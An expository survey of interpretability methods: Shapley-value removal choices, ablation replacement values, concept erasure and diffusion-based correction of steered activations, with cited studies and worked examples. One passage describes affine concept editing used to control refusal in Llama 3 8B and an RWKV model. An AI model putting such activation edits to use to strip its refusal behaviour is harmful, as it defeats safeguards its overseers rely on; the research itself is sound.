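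The detector was working properly. Marginal removal mixes records whose hidden value is 0 with records whose hidden value is 1, and these mixtures are outliers. The explanation is wrong because it compares a real outlier with artificial ones. Unnatural inputs can therefore make an explanation wrong even when the model responds to them reasonably.

Conditional values also have a clear meaning when the model is accurate. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of inputs. The conditional values of the original forest matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each input to these separate forests. For a perfect model, $v(S)$ is the probability of the outcome given the inputs in $S$, which depends only on the data. This is also a limitation, because any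 two perfect models get the same explanation even if they compute the answer differently.

### The argument for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional removal confuses observing an input with changing it. Their case rests on Judea Pearl's theory of causality, which writes $do(X_S = x_S)$ for setting variables to chosen values. They distinguish a person's actual attributes from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The attributes may affect each other in the world, but the program's output depends only on the numbers. If we set some of these numbers and leave the others alone, the others keep their usual joint distribution, so

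$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is marginal removal. At $k = 0$ in the two-input example, observing that $x_2$ is 1 tells us that $x_1$ and the output are also 1, but setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves the average output at 0.5 because it tells us nothing about $x_1$. The causal effect of $x_2$ is therefore zero, which is the value marginal removal gives. Janzing and colleagues use this case as their main example.

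SHAP's original theory used conditional removal, which the software approximated with marginal removal. The approximation is exact if the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues think the theory should have used marginal removal in the first place, and they warn against trying to improve the software by bringing it closer to conditional removal.

Their experiments are less persuasive than their argument. They used linear models and defined the true contribution of input $j$ as its coefficient times its deviation from its mean. Marginal Shapley values had smaller errors than conditional ones on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals this product, apart from sampling error. The experiments therefore show how far conditional values can differ from marginal ones, but they give no independent reason to prefer either.

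Neither side's main argument refutes the other. Janzing and colleagues correctly describe what happens when someone changes one number and leaves the rest unchanged. A clamp is an intervention of this kind, and its result is a fact about the network. At $k = 4$, changing $x_2$ from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 5. That is also a fact, but it is irrelevant to any prediction the model makes in use, and Frye and colleagues object to giving such facts any weight.

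Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, report that Chen and colleagues (2020), in *True to the model or true to the data?*, advised choosing between marginal and conditional attributions based on the application. For example, a bank that wants to know what happens if applicants misreport one entry needs the marginal answer. A regulator who wants to know whether decisions reflect information about sex would find the conditional answer more useful.

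Conditional and marginal removal both have drawbacks for studying a model's mechanism. Conditional removal can't distinguish a model that uses $x_1$ from one that uses $x_2$. Marginal removal can, but its attributions may mostly reflect how the model behaves on impossible inputs.

### Which axioms fail

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared the methods by the axioms they satisfy. One of their objections, as Janzing and colleagues recount, is that conditional removal can credit an input that the model ignores. This is consistent with the axiom that denies credit to irrelevant inputs, because the axiom covers only inputs that never change $v$. Under conditional removal, adding $x_2$ changes $v$ even at $k = 0$.

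Their other objection also applies to marginal removal. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the inputs are independent, $x_1$ is 2 with probability $p$ and otherwise 1, and $x_2$ is 2 with probability $q$ and otherwise 1. At $(2, 2)$, the credits are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$. If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the credits are 0.1 and 0.9, even though the function treats the inputs identically and both equal 2. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is sensible because the credits explain why the output differs from its average, and 2 is a more unusual value for $x_2$. Baseline removal avoids the asymmetry if both inputs have the same baseline value, but the credits then depend on which value the researcher picks.

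Two other proposals account for causes in the outside world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) applies Pearl's calculus to the real attributes instead of the program's inputs, so that setting one attribute can change others that depend on it. Frye, Rowat and Feige instead count only the input orders in which known causes come before their effects. In their census model, marital status and relationship were so closely correlated that they got equal conditional credit, while marginal removal showed a stronger direct dependence on marital status. When sex, age, race and native country had to come first, sex got the most credit because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours. This is useful for questions about discrimination, but even less informative about which inputs the model uses.

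### Compromises between the two

Yeh and colleagues argue that conditional removal is also open to manipulation. Written out, its value is

$$v(S) = \frac{\int f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,dx'_{\bar S}}{p(x_S)},$$

where $p$ is the density of the data. If the values in $x_S$ are rare, the division by $p(x_S)$ magnifies whatever the model does in that rare region. Someone could change the model's output for one person in a thousand, which an accuracy test would hardly notice, and transform the conditional explanation for that person. This is compatible with Frye and colleagues' result, which covers models that behave identically on all the data.

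Their solution is to fill the gap with a baseline and multiply the output by the density of the combined input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Weighting a model's output by the density of the data gives impossible combinations of inputs no weight. To test this method, Yeh and colleagues trained an income model that depended on sex. They then retrained it to reverse this dependence for inputs unlike the data, while keeping over 99 per cent of its test predictions the same. Under baseline and marginal removal, the credit assigned to sex became negative. It fell by more than half under two estimates of the conditional value, although for one of these the attack altered the auxiliary network that computes the explanation, which requires access to that network. Under the density-weighted value, the credit fell only slightly.

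Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this method explains $f$ times the density $p$ instead of $f$. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables and $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/2)$, so $x_1$ cancels out of the product. When the method averages over random baselines, it gives $x_1$ no credit, even though $f$ depends only on $x_1$.

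Taufiq and colleagues instead use marginal removal but discard any filled-in case outside a chosen region $Z$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\big].$$

The region $Z$ might be the smallest one that holds 99.9 per cent of the data. As $Z$ grows, the result approaches ordinary marginal removal, and as $Z$ shrinks, the model's behaviour on unusual inputs affects it less.

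They tested this on a function equal to $x_1$, with a second input $x_2$ that has a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$ but no effect on the output. Over 500 cases, marginal removal never gave $x_2$ more credit than $x_1$. The new method did so in 4 per cent of cases, the density-weighted method in about 20 per cent and conditional removal in over 30 per cent. They then added $5x_2$ to the function outside the region that holds nearly all the data. With this change, marginal removal gave $x_2$ more credit in more than half of cases, and the new method did so in about 10 per cent, the lowest of the four.

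In a version of Slack and colleagues' attack where the unrelated inputs were correlated with race, only the new method ranked race first more often than an unrelated input. But Taufiq and colleagues treat the unaltered model's marginal values as the truth, so their comparison assumes Janzing and colleagues' position in the dispute. Someone who wanted to know which inputs carry information about the decision would not count all of the conditional method's choices as errors.

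Neither compromise resolves the two-input example. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the density-weighted method gives zero to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and divides the remaining 0.5 equally, so each input gets 0.25. Taufiq and colleagues' method gives the same result if $Z$ contains only the two real cases. Neither result depends on $k$, but both methods credit $x_2$ even when the model doesn't use it. When two inputs are perfectly correlated, no natural input shows the effect of changing one alone, so a method that avoids unnatural inputs can't measure that effect.

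### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional removal is also hard to carry out. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets to keep, and each needs its own distribution for the removed inputs. Frye and colleagues could estimate these distributions directly from the drug data because it had only ten yes-or-no inputs. For larger problems they tested two approximations. One is a generative model that produces plausible values for the missing inputs. The other is a surrogate, a second network that learns to predict the original model's output from an incomplete input.

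The estimates were scored by the average squared difference between the model's output on a complete test case and the output estimated from a random subset of its inputs. Even the best possible estimate has some error, because the missing inputs carry information.

| Data | Marginal removal | Generative model | Surrogate | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
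| Abalone age | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The surrogate did best on every dataset and came close to the optimum where Frye and colleagues could compute it. It also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model as the generative approach. However, each new model needs its own surrogate, while one generative model can be used with every model trained on the same data.

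Yeh and colleagues point out a flaw in the surrogate's training objective. On a finite dataset, the best possible surrogate averages the model's output over the training records that match the inputs it receives. If the inputs are continuous, usually only one record matches, so any single input is enough to identify the whole record. Whichever input comes first then gets all the credit, and every input ends up with the same average credit. Sundararajan and Najmi had made the same criticism of averaging over matching records directly. However, a surrogate that had memorised its training records would do badly on new ones, and the errors in the table come from test data. The flaw therefore seems to be mainly a risk for very flexible surrogates and small datasets.

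Yeh and colleagues found that samples from the generative approach can change inputs that were supposed to stay fixed. The approach also takes longer to train. For a classifier of 50 kinds of image, training a surrogate took them 2,976 seconds, compared with 74 seconds for the simpler network that their density-weighted method needs. The estimation is even harder for activations, which have thousands of coordinates.

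Recent work has looked for ways to stay near the data with less computation. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that predicts one input from the others, shuffles the prediction errors between records, and adds them back to the predictions. This keeps most of the correlation but can still produce impossible values. For example, when two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, some of the new values are below 0 or above 1.

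Their correction first replaces each value with the corresponding quantile of a normal distribution. On that scale, it predicts the values, shuffles the prediction errors and adds them back. It then converts the results to the original units, which keeps every new value within the observed range. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the inputs, meaning that the inputs depend on each other only in the way that variables in a multivariate normal distribution do. Hooker and Mentch's simulated data meet this condition by design, but real data with separate clusters or strict logical rules, such as the one linking sex and pregnancy, generally do not.

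Borgonovo and colleagues also make clear that restricting the shuffle changes what it measures. For a model that predicts perfectly, and with squared error as the loss, permutation importance is

$$\nu_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - f(X'_j, X_{-j}))^2\big],$$

where $X'_j$ is the new value of input $j$ and $X_{-j}$ stands for the other inputs. Drawing $X'_j$ from its overall distribution gives one quantity and drawing it conditionally gives another, and more data will not bring the two together. In the two-input example, the conditional version is zero for both inputs, since the new value always equals the old one. The marginal version is $(1+k)^2/2$ for $x_1$ and $k^2/2$ for $x_2$.

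Another of their methods moves an input only to the edges of a narrow interval around its actual value, so the model never predicts far from a real case. But as Hooker and Mentch noted of local methods in general, small changes will make an input appear to have no effect if the output changes only at a threshold far from the observed data.

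## Choosing the value that replaces a removed feature

Removing part of a network requires choosing a value to replace it, just as removing an input does. Most published comparisons of replacement values concern whole components, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. Let $A(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$, and let $a$ be the value that replaces it. For an SAE feature, $A(x)$ is the coefficient $f$, and replacing it means clamping $f$ to $a$.

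### Zero and the mean

Zero ablation sets $a = 0$. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components, because there is no reason to expect the model to treat it as neutral. Mean ablation uses the average over a reference set of inputs $D$:

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')].$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, which tests whether the model depends on the component at all. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, which tests whether the model depends on the information that varies between inputs. If every prompt is Python code, a feature for Python has nearly the same coefficient throughout, so mean ablation hardly changes it, even if the model relies on it heavily.

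The usual replacement value for an SAE feature is zero. Suppose a feature is active on 1 per cent of web tokens, with an average coefficient of 5 on those tokens. Its overall mean is 0.05, so mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. But if the reference set consists of biology questions and the feature is active on half of their tokens, the mean is 2.5. Mean ablation then leaves much of the feature in place and adds it to tokens where it was absent.

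Setting a coefficient to zero can also do damage that has little to do with the feature's meaning. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied layers where a few huge values put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE may rebuild that direction from several features whose perpendicular components cancel out. Suppose two unit-length features rebuild a vector of length 10, and each has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Each then needs a coefficient of $10/(2 \times 0.3) \approx 16.7$. Removing only one feature leaves an error of 16.7, nearly all of it perpendicular to the vector, which is larger than the error of 10 from removing both.

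In GPT-2, for the 50 features that zero ablation ranked as most important, removing only the sideways parts reproduced 97.5 per cent of the total effect. About 47 of these features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

### Values from other inputs

Resample ablation takes the component's value from another, randomly chosen input:

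$$a = A(X'), \qquad X' \sim D.$$

Replacing a component's value with one it produces on another input is marginal removal inside the network. The new value may be inconsistent with the rest of the current activation.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses resampling to test explanations. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For example, if a feature matters only because it shows whether a text is about natural selection, swapping its coefficient between two such texts should not change the model's behaviour. The experimenter makes the swaps that the hypothesis allows and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

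The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three arguments against zero and mean ablation. One is that both can insert a value that the component never produces, since even the mean may lie in a gap between clusters of real values. Another is that their effect on performance can be accidental. Suppose setting an unimportant module to its mean raises a model's numerical predictions. The module will look useful on data where the predictions are already too high, and harmful where they are too low.

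The third argument is that a model trained to cope with missing parts might switch to a backup module when another module outputs zero. Zero ablation would then make the zeroed module look unimportant. Replacing the module's output with its value from another input wouldn't trigger the backup, so performance would fall.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, would count part of that fall as an artefact. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts information that suggests a different input or contradicts the rest of the activation. Suppose a model relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If that information is deleted, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, but if the component's value is replaced with its value from the other input, the model will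 be certain of the wrong label. By this reasoning, Farrell and colleagues' clamp, which made the model confidently wrong, looks more like spoofing than deletion.

The disagreement is partly about the claim being tested. If a hypothesis implies that a component's output makes no difference, any realistic value should be harmless, so misleading values are a fair test. But if the goal is to measure how much the model loses without the component, misleading values exaggerate the loss.

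Matched inputs reduce the problem. In counterfactual ablation,

$$a = A(\pi(x)),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is a version of the same prompt without the relevant information. In the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John, for instance, $\pi(x)$ uses other names. Most tokens stay the same, so the new value is more likely to suit its context. Li and Janson note that the method depends on prompts that line up token by token, which may be impossible to write for general behaviours. The replacement also still depends on the prompt, so it may carry useful information about it. In experiments on protein models, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that the choice of matched input affected the size of the circuit (the set of components judged sufficient for the task) more than the underlying mechanism.

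Zeroing can reduce an effect just by disrupting the model, so it is useful to also swap in values from another condition and check whether the output changes as expected. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of two symbols, which shifted its preference between two words. They zeroed selected attention heads to see how much of the shift disappeared, then gave the same heads their average outputs from the opposite condition to see whether the preference moved by the expected amount. With one ordering of the symbols, a single head accounted for 91 per cent of the shift on the first test and scored 97 per cent on the second. With the reverse ordering, 12 heads reached only 66 and 76 per cent.

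### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, looks for the constant that changes the model's output least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the normal output, $M_A(X, a)$ is the output with $a$ in place of the component's value, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage from individual constants. Any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. If the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the mean.

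There is no general formula for $a^*$, so researchers find it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, starts from the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers, using the two-name task. The table's middle column shows, for the median component, the damage from the optimal constant as a percentage of the damage from each replacement. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from matched inputs.

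| Replacement | Optimal constant's damage, as a share of this one's (%) | Rank correlation with matched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Value from a random input | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Mean over matched inputs | 31.7 | 0.833 |
| Value from a matched input | 88.9 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100 | 0.907 |

For a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was therefore avoidable without giving the model any information about the input.

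The formula does not keep $a^*$ within the component's normal range. Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimal constant may activate mechanisms that the model did not use before, though they think this is unlikely on complex tasks. Liu and Chen's trained edits did exploit planted pathways, which is a reason for caution. The risk may differ for optimal ablation, however, because it is meant to preserve the answer, whereas those edits were meant to change it.

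The optimal constant also depends on the reference set. If a feature has a coefficient of about 10 on every reference prompt, the constant will be about 10, and the ablation will remove almost nothing.

### How often the choice changes the conclusion

Sometimes different replacements lead to the same conclusion. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing certain heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether they were replaced with zero, the mean or a value from a matched prompt. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer ranked as most important for factual recall in GPT-2 small under swapping, zero ablation and mean ablation, but the effect sizes differed.

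In other cases, the finding depends on the replacement value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the kind of inputs used to find them. With resampling, the circuits had a small, statistically significant advantage on those inputs in every model. With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it disappeared or reversed. The paper attributes the advantage under resampling to the resampled activations.

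The design of the experiment can matter more than the choice of replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for heads that act as backups for other heads. Removing one head at a time identified them with an AUROC between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement. A method that also scored heads after other heads had been removed reached 0.941 to 0.974 across the four replacements tested.

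*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation after finding that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy. A circuit that works when everything outside it is set to its mean may therefore fail under the resampling that causal scrubbing uses.

### Removing a concept relative to a reference point

Directional ablation is meant to remove a concept by setting an activation's projection onto a direction to zero. This can backfire because a projection of zero doesn't always mean the concept is absent. In Mayne and colleagues' study, activations normally have a projection far below zero onto the encoder direction of feature 4888. Setting that projection to zero would leave only the encoder's bias of 86.20, which would activate the feature strongly.

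Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct for this with affine concept editing (ACE). If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations with and without a behaviour, and $r = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, then

$$h' = h - \mathrm{proj}_r(h) + \mathrm{proj}_r(\mu_-) + \alpha r,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_r$ is the part of a vector that lies along $r$. Suppose the average position along this direction is 12 when a model refuses a request and 8 when it complies. Directional ablation moves every activation to 0, far below both averages. ACE with $\alpha = 0$ moves it to 8, and with $\alpha = 1$ to 12. In a recurrent language model from the RWKV family, directional ablation produced nonsense, while ACE produced coherent text.

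In Llama 3 8B, control over refusal was most complete at about $\alpha = -0.5$ and $1.5$, slightly outside the range between the two averages. This gives some support for overshooting, but only by half that range. For feature 9163, overshooting by half of the recorded maximum would put the coefficient at about −5.4, well short of the point where the answer began to change.

Another approach is to remove everything that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change. For a concept that is either present or absent, and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula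 simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages and $\mu$ is the overall average. The activation moves along $\delta$, and the correlations in $\Sigma$ help determine how far. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that directional ablation is the same edit when activations have mean zero, unit variances and no correlations.

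Smaller edits can lead to different conclusions. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations. Removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. Both concept-removal methods erase the linear information, so the older one would have made the model seem much more dependent on parts of speech. In BERT, removal had its largest effect at layer 6 with another older method, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17.

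LEACE moves the average activations of texts with and without a concept to the overall average, which may be typical of neither group. If half the texts contain the concept and the group averages are 10 and 0, both become 5. ACE can instead move activations to the average for texts without the concept. In preliminary tests by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE did not improve control over refusal and often made it worse. LEACE also leaves any traces of the concept that only a nonlinear classifier could find.

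### What conditional sampling can and cannot do

The most direct way to apply conditional sampling to an activation is to redraw one value from its distribution given all the others. Li and Janson explain why this usually fails inside a network. Neurons in a layer are so closely related that the rest almost determine the value of any one, so the new value would be nearly the same as the old one.

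An experimenter can instead fix the feature's coefficient and resample the rest of the activation. For a coefficient of −20, which the SAE never outputs, no activations exist to sample from. The experimenter can use data to estimate what the activation would look like in this context at a coefficient of zero, the closest value that the SAE does output.

Matched prompts give the most direct evidence of what the replacement value should be. For the question about antibiotic resistance in bats, one could reword the correct option until feature 9163 switches off, then record the activations at the corresponding tokens. These are real activations from nearly the right context, but the rewording also changes more than this feature. Transplanting only the feature's coefficient would avoid this, but that coefficient is zero in the reworded prompt, so the result is the same as zero ablation.

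If no good rewording exists, researchers could search ordinary text for tokens where the coefficient is zero and the rest of the activation is similar. Using one of these neighbours guarantees a real activation, but averaging several may not. The closest neighbours may be tokens where the feature only just failed to activate, so they could still carry some of the concept. A useful check is whether the result changes when the search excludes tokens whose encoder input is close to the activation threshold.

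A Gaussian model needs less data per context. It treats the activation and the coefficient as jointly normal, so changing the coefficient from $f$ to $v$ changes the expected activation by

$$(v - f)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

A clamp moves the activation along the decoder direction $d$, while the Gaussian edit moves it along the direction in which activations usually change with the feature. For a feature that is either on or off, that direction is the difference between the average activations with and without it. The edit is then ordinary mean-difference steering, and is just as imprecise.

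A learned generative model could represent clusters and curved relationships that a Gaussian misses. One would train it on ordinary activations, then sample activations in which the removed feature's coefficient is zero, given the preceding text. This is a different problem from using a learned model to repair an activation after an edit. The samples will be least reliable where the training data contain few similar contexts. A test on matched prompts, where the true activation is available, would show how far to trust any of these estimates.

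### Two correlated features

Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8. To use a Gaussian model, measure each by its projection, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that negative values are possible. The expected value of feature 2, given feature 1, is then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1] = 0.8\,x_1.$$

When feature 1 is 2, the expected value of feature 2 is 1.6. Moving feature 1 to 0 lowers the expected value of feature 2 to 0. The table compares changing feature 1 alone with also moving feature 2 to its new expected value.

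| Edit | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.6 | 2.00 |
| Feature 1 to 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.67 |
| Feature 1 to 0, with feature 2 adjusted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 to −6 | −6 | 1.6 | 12.24 |
| Feature 1 to −6, with feature 2 adjusted | −6 | −4.8 | 6.00 |

When feature 1 is set to zero, the adjustment gives a plausible pair of values, but it also changes feature 2. Suppose the model's output depends only on feature 2 and changes by 2 per unit. Editing feature 1 alone then has no effect, while the adjusted edit changes the output by −3.2. An experimenter who attributed that change to feature 1 would be wrong about what the model uses. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* calls the difference between the two effects an omitted-variable term.

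The experimenter can separate the effects of two features by changing each one alone and then both together. The single edits are less natural, but without them the experimenter can't tell which feature mattered.

When feature 1 is set to −6, the formula still gives a value for feature 2, but only by extending a line far beyond the data. That value is consistent with feature 1, yet the pair is still 6 units from the centre, further out than all but about one in 66 million points. No value of feature 2 can bring the pair closer, because feature 1 is already six standard deviations from its mean. Extrapolating to a negative SAE coefficient has even less support.

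Conditional sampling also can't predict how the model will respond to such an edit. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that, without further assumptions about the network, recorded activations and outputs do not determine even the sign of an edit's effect if the average edit has a component outside the space those activations span. In its experiments, with at most eleven prompts per group, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside that space. Running the edited model shows the response, but there is no ordinary case to compare it with.

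### Matching the replacement to the claim

To claim that a model needs the information in a feature, an experimenter should replace the feature's value with the optimal constant, computed on a reference set where the concept is sometimes present and sometimes absent. If even that constant does substantial damage, spoofing is a less likely explanation. A lack of damage is weaker evidence that the model doesn't need the information. As *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out, a component can be important even if removing it has no effect, because another may carry the same information. Pushing the coefficient to −20 does not solve this problem, because it adds spoofing and leaves the other component in place.

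To test whether a model normally uses a feature, an experimenter should swap the feature's values between matched inputs in both directions. If the model uses feature 9163 to choose the right option in a text about natural selection, giving the feature its value from a matched text without natural selection should weaken that choice, and the reverse swap should strengthen it in the matched text. The experimenter should do this first with the other features held fixed and then with the whole activation replaced, to see how much of the effect depends on what normally changes alongside the feature.

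A coefficient of −20 is acceptable when the claim is only that the edit has a particular effect on behaviour. The evidence for that claim is how reliably the edit works on new prompts and what else it changes.

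## Moving an edited activation back towards normal ones

An experimenter can make the edit as planned and then adjust the result until it looks more like an activation that text produces, instead of choosing a better replacement value. Other methods build the same constraint into the edit. Developers of these methods mostly want better steering, which only has to produce fluent text that shows the intended concept. In an experiment on what a feature does, the adjustment must also avoid restoring the removed feature or changing other features.

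### Adding noise and removing it

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. The paper calls this network a generative latent prior (GLP). Training mixes each activation $z_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $t$,

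$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$ from the mixture. Following its predictions backwards in small steps removes the noise.

The correction of an edit has five steps:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale every coordinate so that ordinary activations have mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Mix the result with an equal part of noise, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$.
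4. Take 20 denoising steps, from $t = 0.5$ down to $t = 0$.
5. Undo the rescaling and let the rest of the language model run.

The noise hides the finer detail of the edited activation, and the GLP fills in detail typical of real activations. Starting from a larger $t$ corrects more but keeps less of the edited activation.

To check how realistic the GLP's output is, the paper generated 50,000 activations from noise and measured their Fréchet distance from real ones. This distance compares the averages and covariances of two sets. For Llama 8B it was 5.93, against 6.91 for an SAE's reconstructions, even though the SAE started from real activations. Two sets of real activations were 2.60 apart, so the generated ones were still more than twice as far away as sampling error would explain. The result for Llama 1B was better, at 0.53 for the largest GLP, 1.99 for the SAE and 0.22 for real activations.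 In the paper's plot of two principal components, the generated activations overlap with real ones, but so do the SAE's reconstructions.

The correction raises the model's loss even when the activations have not been edited. Adding noise to these activations in Llama 8B and then removing it raised the loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstruction. The increase was 0.09 in the instruction-tuned version, which the GLP was not trained on.

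The steering test added the decoder directions of 500 randomly chosen SAE features, each at ten strengths from 0.2 to 2 times the length of an average activation. A language model judged how well the text matched the feature's description and how fluent it was. With the correction, the text showed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. The GLP has no information about which feature is being steered, so this improvement is fairly good evidence that unusual activations cause some of the failures of SAE steering. A poor match between a feature's description and its decoder direction can't be the only cause.

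### How much of the edit survives

A correction that knows nothing about the edit's purpose may also undo part of it. Suppose ordinary activations follow a normal distribution and the GLP has learned it perfectly. Mixing in an equal part of noise and removing it then multiplies an activation's average displacement along each principal component by

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 1}},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of ordinary activations in that direction. The correction therefore shrinks a displacement most where ordinary activations vary least.

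In the earlier example, two features have a correlation of 0.9 and both start at 1.5. The correction keeps 81 per cent of a displacement along the diagonal where they rise together and 30 per cent of one along the other diagonal. The table shows what happens when an experimenter edits only the first feature, with distances given as Mahalanobis distances.

| First feature after the edit | Distance before correction | Average pair after correction | Distance of that average |
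|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (unedited) | 1.54 | (1.21, 1.21) | 1.25 |
| 0 | 3.44 | (0.38, 0.83) | 1.19 |
| −1.5 | 6.71 | (−0.45, 0.45) | 2.02 |
| −3 | 10.09 | (−1.29, 0.07) | 3.10 |

Correcting the second row brings the removed feature back to 0.38. In the last row, the first feature stays negative, but the second falls from 1.5 to almost zero, although the experimenter did not edit it. So, as with conditional sampling, any effect of the corrected edit could come from the change in the second feature.

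Real activations are not normally distributed, and a trained GLP is imperfect, so these numbers are only a guide. But the problem is general, because the correction moves activations towards common combinations of features, and these include any feature that usually occurs with the rest of the activation.

### A trial with clamps in protein models

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) applied the correction to clamped SAE features in ESM-2, a model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They clamped features to try to produce four structures: helices, beta strands, coiled coils and zinc fingers. Only helices became consistently more common with the correction. Beta strands became rarer, no zinc fingers appeared, and coiled coils seemed to increase only because the detector miscounted ordinary helices as coiled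 coils.

The correction worked better with difference-of-means vectors for three chemical properties, such as electric charge. With the correction, steering up and steering down gave clearly different results at strengths where uncorrected steering did almost nothing. The correction also shifted these properties without any steering, so Hinjos and Urcelay had to subtract that shift before comparing the two directions.

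A single correction made an edited activation typical again, as measured by the GLP's training loss. This test is partly circular because the GLP also made the correction. When Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished proteins back into ESM-2, the resulting activations were no more typical with the correction than without it. They attribute this to the procedure that repeatedly rewrites parts of the protein, not to the GLP. Language models don't rewrite earlier text this way, but each token they generate becomes input for the next one. Experimenters should therefore also check activations at later, unedited tokens.

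### Following a curve

Steering in a straight line can produce unusual activations along the way, even when the endpoint is normal. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using concepts whose values have a known order: weekdays, months, letters and ages. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each answer. The seven weekday averages lie around a loop. If they were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22 per cent of the way from the centre to the circle, far from every weekday.

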